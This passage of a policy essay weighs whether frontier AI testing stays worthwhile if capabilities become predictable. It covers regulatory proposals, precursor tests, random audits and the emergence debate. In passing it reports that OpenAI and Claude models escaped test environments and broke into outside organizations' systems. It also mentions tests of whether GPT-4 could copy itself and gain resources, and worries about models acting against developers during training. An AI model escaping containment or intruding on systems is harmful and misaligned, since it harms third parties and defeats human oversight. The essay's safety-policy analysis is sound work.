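Amodei's November proposals would make testing compulsory, with government agencies or licensed outside groups doing it, according to InfoCom. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the other main elements: risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, evaluators with employee-like access, safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

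David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, had attacked an earlier version of the idea in August. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the US motor-vehicle offices known for long lines, and predicted that models would queue for tests while China moved ahead. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying that the plan would become "pure regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would use the regulator to protect themselves from competitors.

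Critics who want stricter rules share part of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Mowshowitz supports testing and audits but doubts that they would constrain the leading companies, which already test their models before release.

Whether a test is useful depends on its cost, not on Anthropic's motives. A fixed testing fee is a small expense for OpenAI but could ruin a startup. A large company could also help write tests that suit its own models. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that applied only to large developers would limit the burden on startups. Letting an agency that takes no money from developers choose the tests would reduce large companies' influence over them.

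Sacks's objection to queues gets stronger as forecasts improve. If everyone trusted an exact forecast, waiting a month for a test result would delay the release with no benefit. Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude models got into the systems of three organizations during similar tests, because Anthropic's testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. A developer that already knew what these models could do would have had little reason to take that risk. Applying the aircraft rule to AI could reduce these delays and risks by letting developers skip only the tests whose results they have shown they can predict.

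### Would disclosure be enough?

A critic could accept all four uses and still object that none of them needs a test, because the law could require developers to disclose their forecasts instead. A forecast would give the government better notice than a test because it could arrive before training began. A legal duty could start when the predicted score passed a threshold. A published forecast would also show a court what the company knew, and a developer that had predicted exactly how its model would help someone build a weapon would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

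The objection holds if the forecast is exact, complete and trusted, because it could then replace the test. Tests are hardest to replace when developers use them to choose safeguards, because the forecast would have to include the model's dangerous answers and not just its score. But a forecast that covered everything relevant to the decision might include those answers. If the law still used a test to trigger a duty, a developer would have to run it, but lawmakers could amend the law.

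Today's forecasts are much less complete, and a company can disclose only what it knows. EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in November that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the companies had not noticed those incidents, a disclosure rule would not have revealed them any sooner.

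Testing can deter developers from hiding dangers, and disclosure cannot replace it in this role. In the earlier example, a developer with a dangerous model gains 1 unit by hiding the danger. Suppose the regulator tests one model in 20, chosen at random, and a developer caught lying must add the safeguards and pay a fine. A developer who lies then has a 95% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 5% chance of paying the fine, so any fine above 19 units makes lying unprofitable on average.

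If the fine works, every test will confirm the developer's forecast. The regulator would still need to keep testing, even if the tests seemed like a waste of money, because developers would otherwise have a reason to lie again. The usual formula for the value of information leaves out this benefit because it treats the chance that the model is dangerous as fixed. Here, the prospect of a test changes what developers report and which models they release without safeguards.

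Random tests would also be cheap, since checking one model in 20 at 0.5 per test costs an average of 0.025 per model. Random audits of developers' inputs could deter lies in the same way, but the regulator would need at least one of the two checks to expect honest forecasts.

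## What the unpredictability claim added, and whether defenders of testing needed it

A few random tests could be worth running even if everyone could predict capabilities exactly. But in 2023, defenders of testing wanted developers to examine every frontier model throughout its development, and some wanted the law to require it. Exact predictions would make part of this work pointless.

### What an exact forecast would remove

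If a developer could predict from scaling trends exactly when its models would gain each capability, that would affect some kinds of testing much more than others.

| Kind of testing | Effect of an exact capability forecast | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for capabilities nobody has listed | Removes it only if the forecast covers every capability | The whole search, if the forecast covers only named tasks |
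| Repeating capability tests during training | Removes most of it | Checks that the training run is going as planned |
| Testing models far below a danger threshold | Removes nearly all of it | Random checks to deter false reports |
| Trials of how much a model helps people do harm | Makes them rarer | Enough trials to learn how scores relate to harm |
| Testing a finished model near a threshold | Removes it for a developer that trusts the forecast | Tests for outsiders who can't check the forecast |
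| Retesting when better tools or prompts appear | Removes it only if the forecast covers future tools | A retest after each unforeseen improvement |
| Attacking safeguards and testing behavior | Shows which models need it most | Nearly all of it |

Searches for unlisted capabilities are a hard case, because a scaling trend predicts scores only on a task that somebody has chosen. As CSET points out, nobody can predict a capability that they haven't thought to measure. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues gave an example from their work at Anthropic in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a task they thought no language model should do. They hadn't trained the models for it, but accuracy rose with size, and the largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with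 66% for COMPAS, a program built to score defendants' risk. A forecaster could have drawn a trend line for this ability only after someone had thought to test for it.

An exact forecast would make most repeated capability tests during training unnecessary, but developers also test for other things at that stage. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes automated tests for comparing versions of the model as training went on. They measured each version's propensity to produce hate speech, or advice on self-harm or crime, when given prompts meant to elicit it.

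Forecasts could save the most time on trials that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that a large trial can take months, while new models appear weekly, so repeating the trial too often could halt testing. It proposes using data from trials of older models to predict the results for new ones. Developers would still need some trials to learn which scores predict harm.

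Even an exact forecast of a model's score can be misleading if better elicitation, such as giving the model better tools, later raises that score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes a test on a common type of memory flaw in software. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. A developer that had predicted the 5% exactly would still have badly underestimated the danger.

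If dangerous capabilities were predictable, red-teaming, which tests safeguards by attacking them, would still be almost as useful. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain that Google DeepMind uses capability tests to decide whether a model needs safeguards and red-teaming to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. A capability forecast could replace only the capability tests.

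### Tests that work only if capabilities are predictable

Developers also test their current models to find out whether it is safe to train the next one. They do this with precursor tests, which measure an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy on such tests. The company sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next risk assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is called the safety buffer. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.

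The warning comes in time only if the dangerous ability follows the precursor at a known distance. Suppose a developer tests every model it trains, and each model uses four times as much compute as the last. If the dangerous ability takes at least four times as much compute as the precursor, at least one model will have the precursor but not the dangerous ability. If it takes only twice as much, there will be such a model about half the time, assuming that the precursor is equally likely to appear anywhere between two models on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the time, the developer will go straight from a model with neither ability to a model with both. If the two abilities appear at the same scale, the developer never gets a warning. A developer that considered these three cases equally likely could expect a warning only half the time.

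Howe's forecasts show how useful it is to know the distance between a warning sign and the capability it precedes. Induction appeared at about 1.19 times the training step at which its warning sign appeared, so a developer that wanted to be sure of seeing the sign first would have to check again before the step count grew by 19%. If it checked only each time the step count doubled, it would get a warning about a quarter of the time.

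Nobody knows how large the gap is between a precursor and a dangerous capability in large models. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions behind precursor tests. The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous ability, and the two must be far enough apart in compute for testers to notice the gap. Developers must also track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms, and forecast accurately from what they find. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify several of these assumptions. For example, a single improvement might produce the precursor and the dangerous ability at once. Developers also have no long record of successful forecasts, and models may become dangerous before developers can build one. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and justify their assumptions,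 and halt development if the justifications are inadequate.

Google DeepMind is more optimistic. Shah and colleagues base its safety plan on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably, without large jumps, as compute, data and research effort increase. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI sped up the research. The assumption lets the company prepare tests and safeguards for the next few increases in scale instead of for arbitrarily powerful models. They write that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, and that adequate protection would be too expensive if progress were completely unpredictable.

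They can tolerate some surprises if these are not too large, frequent or general. In the research on emergence, they found only a few cases where a model went from chance to above 90% in one step of scaling. One was GPT-4's score on a task where earlier models had got worse as they grew, and that step used roughly ten times the training compute. They also cite a finding that forecasts of broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by up to 20 percentage points.

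This is reasonable evidence that general ability doesn't jump, but precursor tests concern particular abilities. Shah and colleagues argue that a jump in one narrow ability is less worrying because a model's other weaknesses would keep it from carrying out a complex plan. Their argument is strongest when the model acts alone. A human attacker can make up for some of the model's weaknesses and try again when it fails, so a jump from 0% to 50% could be enough. An error of 20 points would also be large compared with developers' thresholds, such as OpenAI's 31% for virology questions.

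Unpredictability therefore weakens precursor tests but strengthens the case for testing the finished model. Barnett and Thiergart agree that thorough enough tests could catch a sudden capability for misuse before release. They are more worried about a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because it could cause harm during training or internal use, before anyone had run the final tests.

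### How defenders answered the Mirage paper

Several defenders of the emergence claim replied that partial credit measures the wrong thing. Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is a poor measure of whether a model can add. Anderljung and colleagues answered the critique in an appendix to their July 2023 paper, pointing out that what matters about a self-driving car is how often it crashes.

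They are right that all-or-nothing measures often matter more, and CSET notes that Schaeffer and colleagues never disputed this. But forecasters can sometimes predict an all-or-nothing score from a smooth measure, as with the ten-digit sums.

All-or-nothing scores can also understate danger. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had experts ask the model questions about weapons and enter them into ordinary search engines. The model's answers were often too vague to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. Yet GPT-4 shortened the experts' research, in some cases by several hours without any loss of accuracy. A test that gave credit only for a complete and correct weapons plan would have missed these time savings.

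Anderljung and colleagues reply more convincingly that people often can't know in advance which smooth measure will predict the score they care about. If a model is asked to divide 12 by 3, an answer of 5 is numerically close to the correct answer, 4, but an answer of 36 may reflect more understanding, because the model could have multiplied instead of dividing. Giving partial credit for numerical closeness would produce different trends and forecasts from giving it for understanding. Shah and colleagues similarly warned in 2025 that a focus on smooth measures may be hindsight bias, since researchers choose them after seeing the jumps. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities were "still unpredictable" in the sense that the critique didn't explain which measures would show a jump, or when.

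This was a strong reply in 2023, but it describes a gap in knowledge that research can close. Ruan and colleagues later used weaker models to predict several of the supposedly emergent abilities. People's forecasts improved too. CSET describes competitions run by Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt in which forecasters bet real money on AI progress. In 2021 they greatly underestimated how well language models would do on some tasks a year later, but their 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate.

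Some jumps also remain under a different measure. Wei shows that when models transliterate text into the phonetic alphabet, even the loss bends sharply at a certain scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests further checks, such as dividing the questions by difficulty, and treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it passes them. If a model gets worse at easy questions while it gets better at hard ones, its average score can stay flat and then suddenly rise.

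*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a bigger problem for forecasters. Researchers trained models to add, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting point. The models' scores on sums of unfamiliar lengths fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average. To check whether exact scoring had caused the clusters, the researchers switched to a continuous measure, the loss on whichever token of the answer the model predicted worst, and still found them.

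If dangerous capabilities behave this way, even a perfectly accurate scaling trend could fail to reveal what a particular model can do. Suppose the trend correctly shows that 40% of models of a certain size gain a dangerous ability. For the developer of a model that size, *p* would still be 0.4. At the stakes of the earlier release example, an error-free test would be worth 2.4, almost five times its cost. However, the evidence comes from small models that only do arithmetic, and Howe's work suggests that signs inside a training run could reveal whether a model will gain the ability.

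### Did testing need this defense?

Defenders of testing arguably didn't need the unpredictability claim, because they had other reasons to test. Besides unexpected capabilities, Anderljung and colleagues described two other problems, the difficulty of making safeguards hold and the speed at which models spread. Forecasting capabilities exactly would solve neither, so developers would still have had to test their safeguards before release.

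The opposing view is that these reasons would have justified a much smaller testing program, and that defenders needed unpredictability to explain why so many models required tests, why the matter was urgent, and why the law should compel developers to act.

This is largely true of the number of models. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to cover only models that regulators had good reason to think dangerous. But nobody had a rigorous way to identify those models before training, so they suggested covering every broadly capable model above some amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. They expected any such definition to include harmless models. With exact forecasts, regulators could have left those models out.

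The urgency also depended on unpredictability, at least in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to assume that the next generation of models might pose severe risks, partly because nobody could reliably predict which models would. An exact forecast could have shown that the danger was far enough off for regulators to wait, or that it was one model away, which would have made safeguards more urgent than any warning about surprises did. As of 2026, unpredictability matters less in biology, where OpenAI already treats its models as having reached the High threshold, but it still matters for capabilities that no model is known to have.

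The argument for making testing compulsory doesn't depend on unpredictability. Anderljung and colleagues called for government intervention because they doubted that companies would regulate themselves well enough. That doubt concerns incentives, and a company that could forecast its model's capabilities exactly might still profit from hiding the forecast. Fear of surprises may nevertheless have made legislators more willing to act.

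### Reasons from before the critique

A critic might suspect that defenders came up with their other reasons only after the Mirage paper had weakened their main one. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called a change to a theory progressive if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and ad hoc if it only protects the theory from contrary evidence.

The restated emergence claim does fairly well by this standard. Once defenders stopped relying on how sudden the jumps looked, they claimed that forecasters couldn't use smooth measures to predict the scores that matter. This prediction was testable. It failed for the tasks that Ruan and colleagues forecast, but Schaeffer's own later work on multiple-choice tests supported it. The claim was also less of a retreat than it may seem, because Wei and colleagues had discussed the problem with exact scoring in their original paper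 on emergence.

Lakatos's distinction applies less directly to the case for testing, since a recommendation doesn't predict anything. But dates can show whether defenders already had their other reasons for testing when the critique appeared on April 28, 2023. The two papers that give the fullest argument from unpredictability were published after that date, so only earlier documents can show whether defenders had those reasons by then.

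In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues recommended red-teaming models to discover harms before release. Their main reason was that large models are open-ended, meaning that people can ask them about anything and get a wide range of answers. For example, the makers of the game *AI Dungeon* had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players got it to discuss any topic they liked. Ganguli and colleagues added that abrupt gains in capability "perhaps compounded" the problem. They also found that the toxicity of models' text rose smoothly with size, and they still wanted researchers to measure harms like this one. They urged governments to support outside audits too.

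In the GPT-4 report, published in March 2023, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations helped it understand the model's risks, decide which safeguards to work on first, and build safer versions. It also said it was committed to independent auditing. Only one of the twelve risk areas it listed was "risky emergent behaviors". OpenAI chose areas for outside experts to examine partly based on problems with earlier models and on what interested users, which is a way of looking for known dangers.

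The same report presents prediction and testing as complementary. OpenAI called accurate prediction of capabilities important for safety, and it had recorded its own forecasts of GPT-4's programming scores before training finished. It hoped that developers would routinely record forecasts before training large models. Nothing in the report suggests that better forecasts would make OpenAI's tests unnecessary.

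These documents show that defenders didn't invent the arguments from safeguards and outside scrutiny to escape the critique, but not that the early case for testing avoided claims of unpredictability. Ganguli and colleagues made unpredictability central to their paper. Open-endedness is itself a source of hidden capabilities, and forecasting when each ability appears wouldn't solve that problem unless the forecast also covered what a model does with every input. OpenAI wrote that new capabilities often emerge in more powerful models, as background for the Alignment Research Center's tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources.

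Both arguments were still in use in 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for tests of propensities as well as capabilities, because the likelihood of harm depends on both. It also notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities after release.

The argument from the spread of copied models is harder to date. Anderljung and colleagues published it after the critique, but one of their main examples, the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, happened before the critique. An argument made after the critique can still be good. Regulators need random tests to deter false forecasts only once they rely on forecasts, so hardly anyone had reason to argue for random tests on those grounds in 2023.
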